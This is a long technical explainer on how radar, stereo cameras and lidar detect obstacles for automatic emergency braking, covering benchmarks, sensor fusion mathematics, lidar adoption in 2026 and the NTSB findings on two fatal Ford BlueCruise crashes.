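A radar echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance, because the wave spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back. If a person reflects a hundredth as much as a car, a radar that can just detect the car at 150 m will detect the person only within about 47 m. Motorcycles and bicycles also reflect weakly. Metal corners, such as those on a truck's access ladder or a guard rail post, can return a stronger echo than their size would suggest.

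Radar software separates echoes from noise by keeping only signals above a threshold, which it sets from the signals at neighbouring distances and speeds. It may miss a pedestrian beside a parked car, because the car's strong echo raises the threshold nearby. *SAFERad* examined filters that discard weak echoes and found the usual trade-off, in which stricter filters raise fewer false alarms but miss more objects.

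Some false echoes are strong. A radar wave can bounce off a guard rail or tunnel wall on its way to or from a vehicle, so the echo arrives late and from the wrong direction. The radar reports a ghost vehicle where there is none. Because a guard rail runs alongside the car for a long way, the ghost can last for many measurements, so waiting for more measurements to confirm the vehicle does not remove it.

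These detours, known as multipath reflections, occasionally help. Radio waves can pass under the vehicle ahead and return from the one in front of it, which a camera cannot see. Scholtes and Eckstein also cite an experiment in which radar detected pedestrians hidden between parked cars. A brake engineer can't count on these reflections, because a given street may not have suitable surfaces.

Interference from other cars' radars mostly raises the background noise, which hides weak echoes. It is less likely to create false objects. The problem may grow as more cars carry several radars, particularly in slow city traffic, where cars stay near one another for longer. Possenti and colleagues note that researchers have studied radar faults much less than camera faults, so less is known about how often these problems occur.

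### Fog, rain and snow

Fog affects radar less than it affects a camera because radar uses a longer wavelength. Fog droplets are hundredths of a millimetre across, far smaller than the radar's 3.9 mm wavelength, so they scatter the wave very little. They are much larger than the wavelength of light, which is why a camera loses contrast. Scholtes and Eckstein found little or no reported effect of fog or airborne dust on radar.

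Large raindrops are close enough in size to the radar's wavelength to weaken the signal and reflect some of it back, which shortens the radar's range in heavy rain. Snow has less effect because ice disturbs the wave less than water does, though wet snow is worse than dry. On the sensor itself, a film of water can bend the beam, but clear ice has no measurable effect. Volvo Cars warns drivers in *Radar sensor* that heavy rain or slush can block the radar.

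Radar compensates well for the camera's limits in fog and darkness, but less well in a downpour, which impairs both sensors.

### Imaging radar

Imaging radar is also called 4D radar because it measures distance, speed, horizontal direction and elevation. It adds antennas one above another, so that the same comparison of phases that gives horizontal direction also gives elevation. Manufacturers can add antennas by connecting several radar chips or by fitting more antennas to one chip.

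Measuring elevation largely solves the problem of the bridge. From 86 m away, where a car at 120 km/h has to start braking, a bridge 5 m above the radar is 3.3 degrees above the horizontal, so a radar that resolves 2 degrees vertically can distinguish it from a stopped car. A drain cover is harder to distinguish. If the radar sits half a metre above the road, the cover is only a third of a degree below the horizontal at that distance, too close to the direction of a car's bumper for this radar to separate the two. Angle alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the car can drive over the object.

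Conventional radar can estimate an object's height indirectly. Part of each echo bounces off the road on its way back, alternately strengthening and weakening the direct echo as the car approaches. This alternation is faster for high objects than for low ones. Researchers have used the difference to estimate height, but the car has to move closer to the object before the pattern can be measured.

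More antennas also produce more data. One frame from the imaging radar in K-Radar, a research dataset recorded in varied weather, takes up 260 megabytes. In *RADE-Net*, Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026) compressed it to 21 megabytes before passing it to a neural network. The compression took 1.1 seconds per frame, far too slow for braking, although they had not yet tried to speed it up.

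### Measured results

Leitgeb and colleagues, some of whom work for the radar chip maker Infineon, tested their network on K-Radar with no camera or lidar. They compared it with published networks that combine sensors, including DPFT (2024), which uses a camera and radar, and MixedFusion (2025), which uses a camera and lidar. The scores below are average precision for cars, on a scale from 0 to 100. A network scores higher when it finds more of the real cars and reports fewer false ones.

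| Weather | Radar alone | Camera and radar | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60.7 | 55.7 | 84.5 |
| Fog | 85.4 | 63.1 | 53.3 |
| Rain | 55.4 | 49.0 | 55.3 |
| Sleet | 63.6 | 51.6 | 49.6 |
| Light snow | 68.6 | 50.5 | 68.7 |
| Heavy snow | 67.6 | 50.5 | 44.9 |

Radar scored far higher than the camera and lidar in fog, sleet and heavy snow, no higher in rain or light snow, and far lower in normal weather. Only comparisons within a row are fair, because the recordings made in fog differ from the others in how many vehicles they contain and how far away these are. The table therefore does not show that radar works better in fog than in clear air. The networks also differ in design as well as in sensors, so the lower scores for camera and radar combined do not show that adding a camera does harm.

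The table has no column for a camera alone, but K-Radar's images suggest how one would have performed. *RAF* (2026) sorted the 58 recordings by what the camera could see. In nine, snow, rain or fog covered the whole image and no object was visible, so a single-camera system would have detected nothing. In another 28, part of the image was hidden. The researchers who made K-Radar sought out bad weather, so these counts don't show how often a driver meets such conditions.

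Detecting pedestrians and cyclists remains the main weakness. When Leitgeb and colleagues trained the network on four types of road user, it scored 57 for cars, 41 for buses and trucks, 5 for pedestrians and 1.5 for bicycles. It often confused trucks with cars, which may matter little for automatic braking. The pedestrian and bicycle scores are too low to be useful, partly because K-Radar contains few examples of either. A larger dataset might improve them, but weak echoes and stray signals from larger objects nearby would still be a problem.

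The network was also imprecise about height. In the table, a detection counts if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 30 percent, measured as intersection over union. Raising the requirement to 50 percent reduced the overall score for cars from 64 to 39. When the boxes were compared from above, ignoring height, the score fell only from 69 to 62. Most of the error was therefore in height, the dimension that imaging radar is supposed to add. The test also extended only to 72 m, which is less than the distance a car needs to stop from 120 km/h.

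*4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, lists further difficulties. Echoes are still sparse and unevenly spread over an object. A place that returns no echo is not necessarily empty, so radar can't confirm that a road is clear. A network trained on one radar may also do badly with another, because each manufacturer arranges the antennas and filters the echoes differently.

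The review also recommends that researchers report detection scores separately for objects at different speeds. Current tests usually group objects by type, distance or weather, so the published scores do not show how much better imaging radar is at detecting a stopped car.

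## What a second camera or a lidar adds

Radar measures distance well but direction poorly, so it has trouble telling a stopped van from a bridge. A second camera or a lidar measures distance and direction together.

### Distance from two cameras

Place two identical cameras side by side, a distance *B* apart, so that they look in parallel directions. An object at distance *Z* lies *X* metres to the right of the left camera's line of sight, and therefore *X* − *B* metres to the right of the other camera's. By the formula for a simple camera, its positions in the two images are

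$$x_L = \frac{fX}{Z}, \qquad x_R = \frac{f(X-B)}{Z}$$

The disparity *d* is the difference between them. *X* cancels out, which leaves

$$d = x_L - x_R = \frac{fB}{Z} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

The software knows *f* and *B* from the factory, so it has to measure only *d*. Differentiating shows what an error in *d* costs:

$$\left|\frac{dZ}{dd}\right| = \frac{Z^2}{fB}$$

This error has the same form as that of the road-contact method, with the spacing between the cameras in place of camera height. Two cameras behind a windscreen are only a few tens of centimetres apart, while a single camera sits more than a metre above the road, so stereo is less accurate for the same error in pixels. The table assumes a focal length of 740 pixels, a spacing of 0.35 m and a camera height of 1.2 m.

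| True distance | Disparity | Stereo, error from one pixel | Stereo, error from a tenth of a pixel | Road contact, error from one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 13.0 pixels | 1.5 m | 0.15 m | 0.5 m |
| 44 m | 5.9 pixels | 7.5 m | 0.7 m | 2.2 m |
| 60 m | 4.3 pixels | 14 m | 1.4 m | 4.1 m |
| 90 m | 2.9 pixels | 31 m | 3.1 m | 9.1 m |

At 90 m, software that matched the two cameras' images only to the nearest whole pixel would be too inaccurate for braking. The software has to match them to within about 0.3 pixels just to be as accurate as the road-contact method is with a one-pixel error.

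### Matching to a fraction of a pixel

To find the disparity, the software takes a small patch of the left image and slides it along the same row of the right image. At each shift it calculates a cost, which is low when the two patches look alike. It then fits a parabola through the lowest cost and its two neighbours, because the bottom of the curve usually lies between two whole pixels. If *C*<sub>0</sub> is the lowest cost and *C*<sub>−</sub> and *C*<sub>+</sub> are the costs one pixel to either side, the correction is

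$$\delta = \frac{C_- - C_+}{2\,(C_- - 2C_0 + C_+)}$$

Suppose the mismatch scores at shifts of 2, 3 and 4 pixels are 30, 10 and 20. The correction is 0.17 pixels, so the disparity is 3.17 pixels and the distance is 82 m. Without the correction, the software would calculate 86 m.

Averaging the many patches that a vehicle covers reduces random errors, but not an error that affects all of them, such as a small rotation of one camera relative to the other. A relative rotation of δ radians changes the estimated distance by about *Z*²δ/*B*. For the cameras in the example, a hundredth of a degree shifts the estimate by 1.8 m at 60 m and 4 m at 90 m, and a sharper image does not reduce this error. Manufacturers therefore mount the two cameras on a rigid frame, and the software keeps checking their alignment as the car drives. The car's pitch causes much less error because it moves both images in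 the same way.

Closing speed is still difficult to measure with two cameras. If each distance measurement at 60 m has an independent error of 1.4 m, the speed calculated from two measurements a tenth of a second apart is typically wrong by about 20 m/s. Stereo software therefore still has to smooth its estimates over time or use the growth of the object's image, as single-camera software does.

### What the second camera makes unnecessary

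The main benefit of stereo is that it calculates distance without assumptions about the road or the object. When the road ahead climbs at 1 percent, the road-contact method gives a distance of 120 m for a van that is 60 m away. Stereo still gives 60 m, plus or minus its matching error. It also gives the right distance for a motorcycle that the network has labelled a car, and for a pedestrian whose feet are hidden behind a parked car.

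Stereo can also reveal an obstacle that the network can't classify. If a box 20 cm high stands on the road 42 m ahead, the line of sight that just clears its top meets the road at about 50 m, so the box's disparity is a full pixel larger than that of the road just above it in the image. A shadow has the same disparity as the road around it. Comparing disparities can therefore reduce both misses and false alarms, which changing the detection threshold cannot do.

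The method weakens at longer range. At 86 m, the stopping distance from 120 km/h, the same box is less than two pixels tall and the difference in disparity is only half a pixel. A stopped car is much easier to detect because it covers hundreds of pixels.

### Subaru's EyeSight

Subaru launched EyeSight, the best-known stereo system, in Japan in 2008. Its two cameras sit behind the top of the windscreen, about 35 cm apart. For most of its history, EyeSight has used only these cameras, with no forward radar, for automatic emergency braking (AEB) and adaptive cruise control.

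EyeSight's software first computes a disparity for each part of the scene. It groups neighbouring areas that lie at the same distance and stand above the road, then uses their shape and movement to classify each group as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else. It finds lane lines in the ordinary image. EyeSight mostly measures distance before it recognises an object, whereas a single-camera system usually has to recognise the object first.

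Subaru has since added other sensors to cover areas outside the stereo pair's view. Some newer models have a third, wide-angle camera to detect pedestrians and cyclists at junctions, and some have radars at the front corners to detect crossing traffic. The two stereo cameras still measure distance straight ahead, so these additions are little evidence against using stereo for that purpose.

### What two cameras share with one

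Both cameras depend on the same light and look through the same windscreen, so darkness, low sun and fog affect both at once. A film of dirt or ice across the glass blocks both. If dirt covers only one lens, the images no longer match, which helps the software notice the fault.

Matching also needs texture. On the plain white side of a trailer, a patch looks the same at every shift, so only the edges yield a disparity, and horizontal edges don't because sliding a patch along them changes nothing. A fence or railing matches equally well at several shifts, and the software may pick the wrong one. Modern matching programs fill such gaps from the surrounding area, which brings back some of the guesswork that the second camera was supposed to remove.

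### How a lidar measures distance

A lidar sends out a short pulse of infrared light and times its return. If the light comes back after a time *t*, the object is at

$$R = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the distance by 15 cm, and the shift is the same at 20 m and at 200 m. Direction comes from where the laser was pointing, or from which part of the detector received the light.

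Most lidars of this kind don't measure speed directly, but they measure distance precisely enough to calculate speed from successive readings. Two readings a tenth of a second apart, each with an error of 3 cm, give a closing speed that is typically wrong by about 0.4 m/s. Some newer designs instead send a continuous beam of changing frequency and measure speed from the Doppler shift, as radar does.

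The lidar measures distance only where a pulse lands, so the spacing of the pulses matters. If neighbouring pulses are an angle θ apart, an object of height *h* and width *w* returns about

$$N \approx \frac{h\,w}{(Z\theta)^2}$$

points. For a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide and a spacing of 0.1 degrees, the numbers are as follows.

| Distance | Gap between points | Points on the pedestrian |
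|---|---|---|
| 42 m | 7 cm | 158 |
| 86 m | 15 cm | 38 |
| 100 m | 17 cm | 28 |
| 200 m | 35 cm | 7 |

The same pedestrian at 100 m covers about 47 pixels in the 740-pixel camera's image, so the two sensors sample the person about equally finely, but each lidar point also includes a distance measurement. Twenty-eight points are ample for detecting something upright standing in the lane, but rather few for identifying it as a person.

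Lidar can also distinguish a stopped car from a bridge or a drain cover, so its software doesn't have to discard stationary objects as radar software does. At 86 m, a bridge 5 m above the sensor appears 33 rows of points higher than a stopped car, and a drain cover returns points level with the road. The software can therefore brake for a stopped vehicle without waiting for a camera to recognise it.

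Most production lidars steer their beams with small moving mirrors. 金融界's *群智咨询：激光雷达从8万美元跌至200美元 中国厂商垄断全球95%市场* (2026), a summary of a market study by a Chinese consultancy, describes this as the usual choice for driver assistance. Older designs that spin the whole sensor are more precise but bulky and expensive, and are now used mainly on driverless taxis and test cars. Designs with no moving parts may eventually replace both.

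According to the same study, lidar resolution has risen rapidly. Ordinary products used to scan 64 or 128 lines, while Huawei now offers 896 and RoboSense, another Chinese supplier, has announced a design with up to 2,160. If spread evenly over a vertical field of view of 25 degrees, 128 lines would be about 0.2 degrees apart and 896 lines less than 0.03. Real products often concentrate their lines near the horizon, where distant obstacles appear, so the line count alone doesn't determine how many points the lidar records on a pedestrian.

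### Where lidar fails

Lidar's clearest advantage over a stereo pair is that it works at night without headlights, because it emits its own light. It works slightly better in the dark, since sunlight adds noise at the detector.

Dark surfaces reduce a lidar's range. When the whole beam lands on the object, the returning light is proportional to the share that the surface reflects and falls with the square of the distance. A lidar that can just detect a surface reflecting 10 percent of the light at 200 m can therefore detect one reflecting 2.5 percent only up to 100 m. Polished black paint can be worse than matt black, since it reflects the beam away like a mirror unless it faces the sensor. Number plates and road signs return so much light that false points can appear around them.

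More laser power would extend the range, but doubling the range for the same object takes four times as much light, and eye safety limits pulse strength. Many car lidars use a wavelength of about 905 nanometres, which the eye focuses on the retina, so the permitted energy is low. At about 1,550 nanometres, the front of the eye absorbs the light before it reaches the retina. A lidar can then send much stronger pulses, but it needs more expensive detectors because ordinary silicon doesn't respond to that wavelength.

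Fog affects lidar badly, because the droplets scatter infrared light about as strongly as visible light. The pulse also has to cross the fog twice. If the fog removes light at a rate α per metre, the returning signal is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{-2\alpha R}}{R^2}$$

In fog with a visibility of 100 m, α is about 0.03 per metre. A lidar that can detect the 10 percent target at 200 m in clear air detects it at only about 48 m in this fog. That leaves almost no margin for a car braking from 80 km/h, and none for one braking from 120 km/h. The low K-Radar score for a camera and lidar in fog is consistent with this calculation.

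Spray causes false alarms in lidar as well as misses. The cloud behind a truck on a wet road reflects enough light to produce a cluster of points that can resemble a solid object. Many lidars record several echoes from each pulse, and the software can use the last one, which often comes from the vehicle beyond the spray. This doesn't work in dense spray, which leaves no later echo. Dirt on a lidar's window blocks its view, just as dirt on a windscreen blocks a camera's.

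Like radar, a lidar can't read signs or traffic lights, so manufacturers add it to cameras and don't replace them.

### Scores on a public benchmark

nuScenes is one of the few public datasets that allow researchers to compare all these sensors on the same roads. Besides the six cameras, its cars carried five conventional radars and a rotating lidar with 32 beams. There is no stereo pair among them. The benchmark asks a network to find objects of ten types and to place a three-dimensional box around each.

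A detection counts as correct if its centre, seen from above, lies close enough to the true centre. The benchmark applies four limits in turn: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. For each limit and type of object it calculates average precision, the measure used in the K-Radar tests. The mean of all these values is the mAP. A second score, the nuScenes detection score (NDS), also takes account of how accurate the correct detections are:

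$$NDS = \frac{1}{10}\left[\,5\,mAP + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(1 - \min(1, e_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The five errors *e<sub>i</sub>* concern position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. Both scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Sensors | Network | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cameras | StreamPETR (2023) | 62.0 | 67.6 |
| Cameras and radar | RaCFormer (2024) | 64.9 | 70.2 |
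| Lidar | LION (2024) | 69.8 | 73.9 |
| Cameras and lidar | IS-Fusion (2024) | 73.0 | 75.2 |

Newer networks have probably raised all four scores, but their order is what would be expected from the physics. The gaps between them are harder to interpret because the networks differ in size and design as well as in sensors. For example, the StreamPETR result comes from a very large image network that would be hard to run in a car.

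Comparing closely related networks shows the effect of the sensors more clearly. BEVDepth, a camera network, scored 35.1 mAP on the validation recordings. CRN (2023), a similar network that used images of the same size but also used the radars, scored 49.0. TransFusion (2022) scored 65.5 on the test recordings with lidar alone and 68.9 with cameras added. Adding radar to a modest camera network helped much more than adding cameras to a lidar network that was already good.

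The benchmark slightly favours lidar because its scores exclude every object that returned no lidar or radar points. If a dark car was too far away for the lidar to register and the radars missed it too, a camera network that finds the car gets no advantage over a lidar network that misses it.

### Why the score does not predict emergency braking

nuScenes scores the detection of vehicles only up to 50 m away, and of pedestrians and cyclists only up to 40 m. It therefore leaves out longer distances, where a camera's distance errors grow most and lidar should help most.

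The score also treats every direction alike. A car parked behind the test vehicle counts as much as one stopped ahead in its lane, although only the second requires braking. Under the loosest limit, a detected position can be off by 4 m, about the width of a lane, so a detection can count as correct even if it puts the obstacle in the wrong lane.

Average precision combines results over a wide range of thresholds, but a production car uses one threshold, chosen to make false alarms extremely rare. A network with higher average precision than another could still miss more vehicles at that threshold.

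The timing of missed detections also matters. Suppose two networks each miss 5 percent of vehicles, counted over all frames. The first misses every vehicle in one frame out of twenty, and the tracking software can easily fill in those gaps. The second misses one vehicle in twenty throughout the approach, which would let the car drive into that vehicle.

Finally, the recordings contain almost no emergencies. The test portion has 150 recordings of 20 seconds each, which is 50 minutes of driving, or 50 km at 60 km/h. The Cadillacs that Flannagan and colleagues followed braked or assisted the driver about once in 16,000 km. Fifty kilometres is too little to measure a phantom-braking rate of practical interest, whatever the sensors. The results are reasonable evidence that lidar locates ordinary traffic more accurately than cameras do, but they don't show how many collisions it would prevent.

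### Lidar in driver-assistance cars in late 2026

Lidar has become common in China. In August 2026, 22.1 percent of new passenger cars there had one, according to 唐, 杨 and 傅 (2026), in *汽车零部件行业汽车智能化月报系列(四十一)*, a monthly report from the broker Guosen Securities. The share had more than doubled in a year. Forward radar was on 63.4 percent of cars and a forward camera on 74.9 percent, so at least 11.5 percent had a forward camera and no forward radar, though some of these may have had lidar or several cameras.

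Lidar suppliers' sales grew even though retail sales of passenger cars in China fell by 22 percent over the first nine months of the year. 赵 (2026), in *速腾聚创三季度激光雷达ADAS销量逆势增200%*, reported that RoboSense sold about 450,000 lidars for driver assistance in the third quarter, three times as many as a year earlier. Its larger rival Hesai shipped 638,100, up 67.6 percent, although 刘 (2026), in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*, notes that this was slightly below expectations because several carmakers had cut their sales targets. These figures are for sensors, and some cars carry more than one.

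Falling prices and regulation each explain part of the growth. 赵 links the demand to new mandatory Chinese safety standards for driver assistance and automated driving, which began to take shape in July and August and encouraged carmakers to fit more sensors as a safety margin. This helps explain why carmakers buy lidar but doesn't measure how much safer the cars became.

Lidar has also spread to cheaper cars. Hesai's filing *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (禾赛科技, 2026) lists a new order from Wuling, a maker of inexpensive cars, for a high-volume model, alongside orders from Cadillac and a leading European carmaker. In *出货飙升之后，激光雷达行业步入大考之年* (董, 2026), an industry official compares the change to airbags and anti-lock brakes going from luxury options to standard equipment.

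The same article describes a recall over a fault in a supplier's manufacturing process that could damage a power chip inside the lidar. When this happened, the car's driver-assistance functions switched off or would not start. The cars had other sensors, but their software did not keep the functions running without the lidar. An additional sensor can thus make a system less available if the designers treat it as essential. The article warns that pressure on prices may tempt suppliers to shorten their testing.

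Carmakers outside China are adopting lidar more slowly. Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, already combines cameras and radar, but it launched its R2 model in June 2026 without lidar. Employees will get the first cars with lidar by the end of the year and customers will get them in 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *Rivian*. Fortune (2025) reported that when Rivian announced the plan, its head of electrical hardware gave the lower cost of the sensors as one reason.

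Some Rivian owners doubt that lidar is worth waiting for. Castillo (2026), in *Rivian Doesn’t Need LiDAR, and Maybe Tesla Was Right All Along*, argues that it gives the software one more input to reconcile, and that hands-free driving already works well on his two cars without it. His experience is limited evidence about rare emergencies, where lidar would have to make a difference. He also mentions that Rivian plans to use data from cars with lidar to train the software of cars without it. Lidar's precise distance measurements would then improve the estimates those cars make from their cameras.

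Other manufacturers have moved away from lidar. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker that had sold cars with lidar since 2021, launched its P7+ without it in November 2024 and then removed it from updated versions of two other models, but kept radar. This decision is better evidence for cameras than most because XPeng gave up lidar software that already worked, although it also wanted to save money.

Volvo's decision to drop lidar is the better-known case, but it is weaker evidence. The company had fitted a roof-mounted lidar from the American supplier Luminar to its EX90 and ES90. According to Smy, Volvo had earlier said that lidar could reduce serious crashes by up to 20 percent. It ended the contract in November 2025, citing supply risk and Luminar's failure to meet its obligations, and Luminar filed for bankruptcy a month later. In July 2026 Volvo confirmed that it had permanently abandoned the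 lidar functions and was compensating owners. Electrek's *Volvo drops lidar for good on EX90 and ES90, pays owner compensation* reports that Volvo paid about $1,900 per car in Norway.

Elon Musk took the news as support for cameras, writing "I did try to warn them." But the software meant to use Volvo's lidar never reached customers, so results with a working lidar can't be compared with results after its removal, and the forecast of 20 percent fewer serious crashes remains untested. Volvo Cars' *EX90 and ES90 vehicles without lidar* says the cars meet Volvo's safety standards with or without the sensor, and the EX90 still has five radars and eight exterior cameras.

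## How sensor signals are combined when they disagree

Sensor fusion is the software that combines signals from a car's sensors into one estimate of what is on the road, which the car uses to decide whether to brake. Signals from a camera and a radar rarely match exactly. The camera software may place a van 99 m away when the radar measures 90 m. In glare, the radar may detect a van that the camera misses. Under a bridge, the radar may receive a strong stationary echo while the camera shows an open lane.

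### Object lists or one network

In the older design, called late fusion, the camera and the radar each have their own software, which produces a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Another program matches the two lists and merges the entries that seem to describe the same object. A manufacturer can buy the camera and the radar from different suppliers and test each separately. If the radar fails, the camera's list is still intact.

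The drawback is that each sensor's software discards weak detections before they can be compared. In the earlier model of detection scores, empty regions score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3. If a van in fog scores 2.8 from the camera and 2.8 from the radar, both programs discard it. Software that added the two scores before applying a threshold would detect the van. The total would be 5.6, and a threshold of about 4.2 would give the same rate of false detections as before, because the sum of two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2.

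The newer design feeds both sensors' signals into one neural network. Most such networks first convert each signal into features, which are numbers that describe each small part of the scene. They then place both sensors' features on a shared overhead map of the road and detect objects there. CRN, the camera-radar network that did much better on nuScenes than a similar camera-only network, works this way.

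A shared network can use weak evidence from both sensors, but it needs training recordings in which their signals line up. At 120 km/h, a car travels 1.7 m in 50 milliseconds, so a timing difference of that length puts the signals 1.7 m apart. If the manufacturer changes the radar, it may have to record new data and retrain the network. Engineers also find it harder to work out which sensor caused a phantom stop, because the network has no separate list of detected objects for each sensor that they could inspect.

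### A weighted average of two distances

When both sensors have measured the same object, the standard method is to average their estimates and give the more accurate one more weight. Each weight is the inverse of the variance, which is the square of the typical error σ. For a camera estimate *Z*<sub>c</sub> and a radar estimate *Z*<sub>r</sub>, the combined distance and its error are

$$\hat{Z} = \frac{Z_c/\sigma_c^2 + Z_r/\sigma_r^2}{1/\sigma_c^2 + 1/\sigma_r^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_c^2 + 1/\sigma_r^2}}$$

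If the errors are independent and the software knows their size, no other weighted average of the two has a smaller expected squared error.

Suppose the camera estimate is 99 m with a typical error of 9 m, and the radar estimate is 90 m with a typical error of 0.5 m. The camera's weight is 1/81, or 0.012, and the radar's is 1/0.25, or 4, so the radar gets 99.7 percent of the total weight. The combined distance is 90.03 m with an error of 0.499 m, almost the same as the radar's alone.

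For direction, the weights are reversed, and the camera gets 99.4 percent. At 90 m, a one-degree error in the radar's angle shifts the measured position 1.6 m sideways, while a one-pixel error in the 740-pixel camera shifts it 0.12 m. A 9 m disagreement about distance is therefore easy to resolve, as long as both sensors have measured the same van.

### When the software matches the wrong objects

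Before the software averages the radar and camera measurements, it has to decide which radar echo belongs to which object in the image. A common test is to divide each difference in position by the expected error, square the results and add them up. In two dimensions, a limit of 9.2 on this sum accepts 99 percent of correct matches, but also some wrong ones.

Suppose a car is standing 90 m ahead and the camera places it at 99 m. The radar's software has discarded the car's echo because the car is stationary, but it is tracking a truck moving at 80 km/h in the next lane, 110 m ahead and 3.5 m to the side. The camera's distance to the car and the radar's distance to the truck differ by 11 m, or 1.2 times the expected error. The sideways difference is 1.8 times the expected error if the radar's angle is uncertain by one degree. The squares of these two ratios add up to 4.8, which is low enough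 for the software combining the signals to match the car to the truck.

The merged object is in the car's own lane, 110 m away and moving at 80 km/h. The distance is wrong by 20 m, but the formula still gives an error of 0.5 m. The wrong speed matters even more, because a car travelling at 120 km/h would now start braking at a gap of about 13 m instead of 86 m. As the car gets closer, the camera's estimate improves and the match eventually fails the test, but by then the car has used up some of its braking distance.

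A more accurate camera would prevent this mistake. If it estimated 92 m with an error of 2 m, the truck would be 18 m beyond that estimate, nearly nine times the expected difference. Improving the camera therefore makes the radar more useful too.

A wrong match can cause phantom braking too. If the software attaches a bridge's echo to a moving car ahead, that car appears to have stopped. The software can also fail to match two measurements of the same vehicle and record it as two objects, each detected by only one sensor. Whether the system then brakes depends on its rule for acting on a single sensor's detection.

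### Brake if either detects a hazard, or only if both do

| Rule for braking | Misses | False alarms | If glare blinds the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects a hazard | Fewer than with one sensor | More than with one sensor | Radar can still trigger braking |
| Both sensors detect it | More than with one sensor | Fewer than with one sensor | The car does not brake |
| Combined confidence passes a threshold | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold | Depends on whether the software knows that the camera is blinded |

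A car that brakes when either its camera or its radar detects a hazard will stop for a van that glare hides from the camera, but also for an overhead bridge that the radar mistakes for an obstacle. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents the needless stop at the bridge, but the car then fails to brake for the van. The Tesla that drove under a semitrailer in Florida in 2016 required agreement for automatic emergency braking (AEB). A car that requires agreement has two sensors but no redundancy in the usual sense, because the failure of either one is enough to prevent braking.

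The third rule calculates how likely it is that the hazard is real. If the sensors' errors are independent, the software multiplies the odds of an obstacle by one factor for each sensor:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{camera signal} \mid \text{obstacle})}{P(\text{camera signal} \mid \text{clear})} \times \frac{P(\text{radar signal} \mid \text{obstacle})}{P(\text{radar signal} \mid \text{clear})}$$

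Suppose that one approach in a thousand has a stationary obstacle in the lane. The camera software detects 90 percent of these obstacles, and wrongly detects one on 0.1 percent of clear approaches. The radar returns an echo from 95 percent of the obstacles, but also from bridges and signs on 5 percent of clear approaches.

| Camera | Radar | Chance that the obstacle is real |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Echo | 94% |
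| Detection | No echo | 5% |
| No detection | Echo | 0.2% |

With a threshold of 90 percent, this car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, although no programmer wrote that rule. A radar echo alone is weak evidence of an obstacle because bridges and signs produce so many echoes.

If the software detects glare in which the camera misses 80 percent of obstacles, the lack of a camera detection is much weaker evidence that the road is clear, and the chance that a radar echo alone indicates a real obstacle rises to 1.5 percent. Using an imaging radar that returns a misleading echo on only 0.1 percent of clear approaches raises the chance further, to 43 percent. That is still too low for an emergency stop, but it could justify a warning or gentle braking. Combining the sensors' confidence levels can therefore reduce both kinds of error, but only if the software has realistic error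 rates for each sensor in the current conditions.

### The two BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise combines cruise control with lane centering and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways. Drivers must keep watching the road, and a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. In early 2024, two 2022 Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise on hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. Both cars had a forward camera, a mid-range radar in the centre of the front bumper and a short-range radar at each corner.

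Ford used different rules for different functions. According to the NTSB, AEB required the combined radar and camera signal to have the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Collision warnings had no such threshold, and radar alone could trigger them for moving objects.

Above a certain speed, cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles. The NTSB puts this limit at 65 mph (105 km/h), while NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts it at 62 mph (100 km/h). Ford set the limit because the software might mistake signs or bridges for stopped vehicles. The company said the software is more likely to select the wrong target at long range, as in the example of the car and the truck. Both Fords were travelling faster than either limit, so only AEB could have braked for the vehicles ahead.

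#### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, one of the cars, a Ford, was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle lane of three. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 400 m, or 12 seconds. At least one of its rear lights was probably on. The Ford hit it without braking or steering away, and the Honda's driver died.

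Investigators do not know what the radar and camera registered. The computer that should have stored this information recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. Other records show that automatic emergency braking was on but that the car never requested braking.

The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact to watch the road. The gaze record shows that he glanced ahead three times in the last five seconds, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. Each glance reset the timer for the next warning. The NTSB found that the probable cause was his distraction and overreliance on the system, and that the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit, which may explain why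 he had stopped there.

#### Philadelphia

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Shortly before the crash, a Hyundai Genesis swerved around the two cars. The Ford then hit the Elantra at 72 mph (117 km/h) and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died.

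This time the car stored the combined radar and camera signal for the last two seconds.

| Time before impact | Vehicle registered ahead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 s | Moving, 71 m ahead, about 5 m to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None | 0 |
| 0.4 s | Stationary, 15 m ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 s | Stationary, 8 m ahead | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis. The Elantra was about 64 m ahead when the record began, but it does not appear in the record until 0.4 seconds before impact. Throughout those two seconds, the camera software detected no threat and reported no blockage. But a small picture saved from the same camera one second before the crash shows the Elantra about 30 m away, with what appears to be a person beside it.

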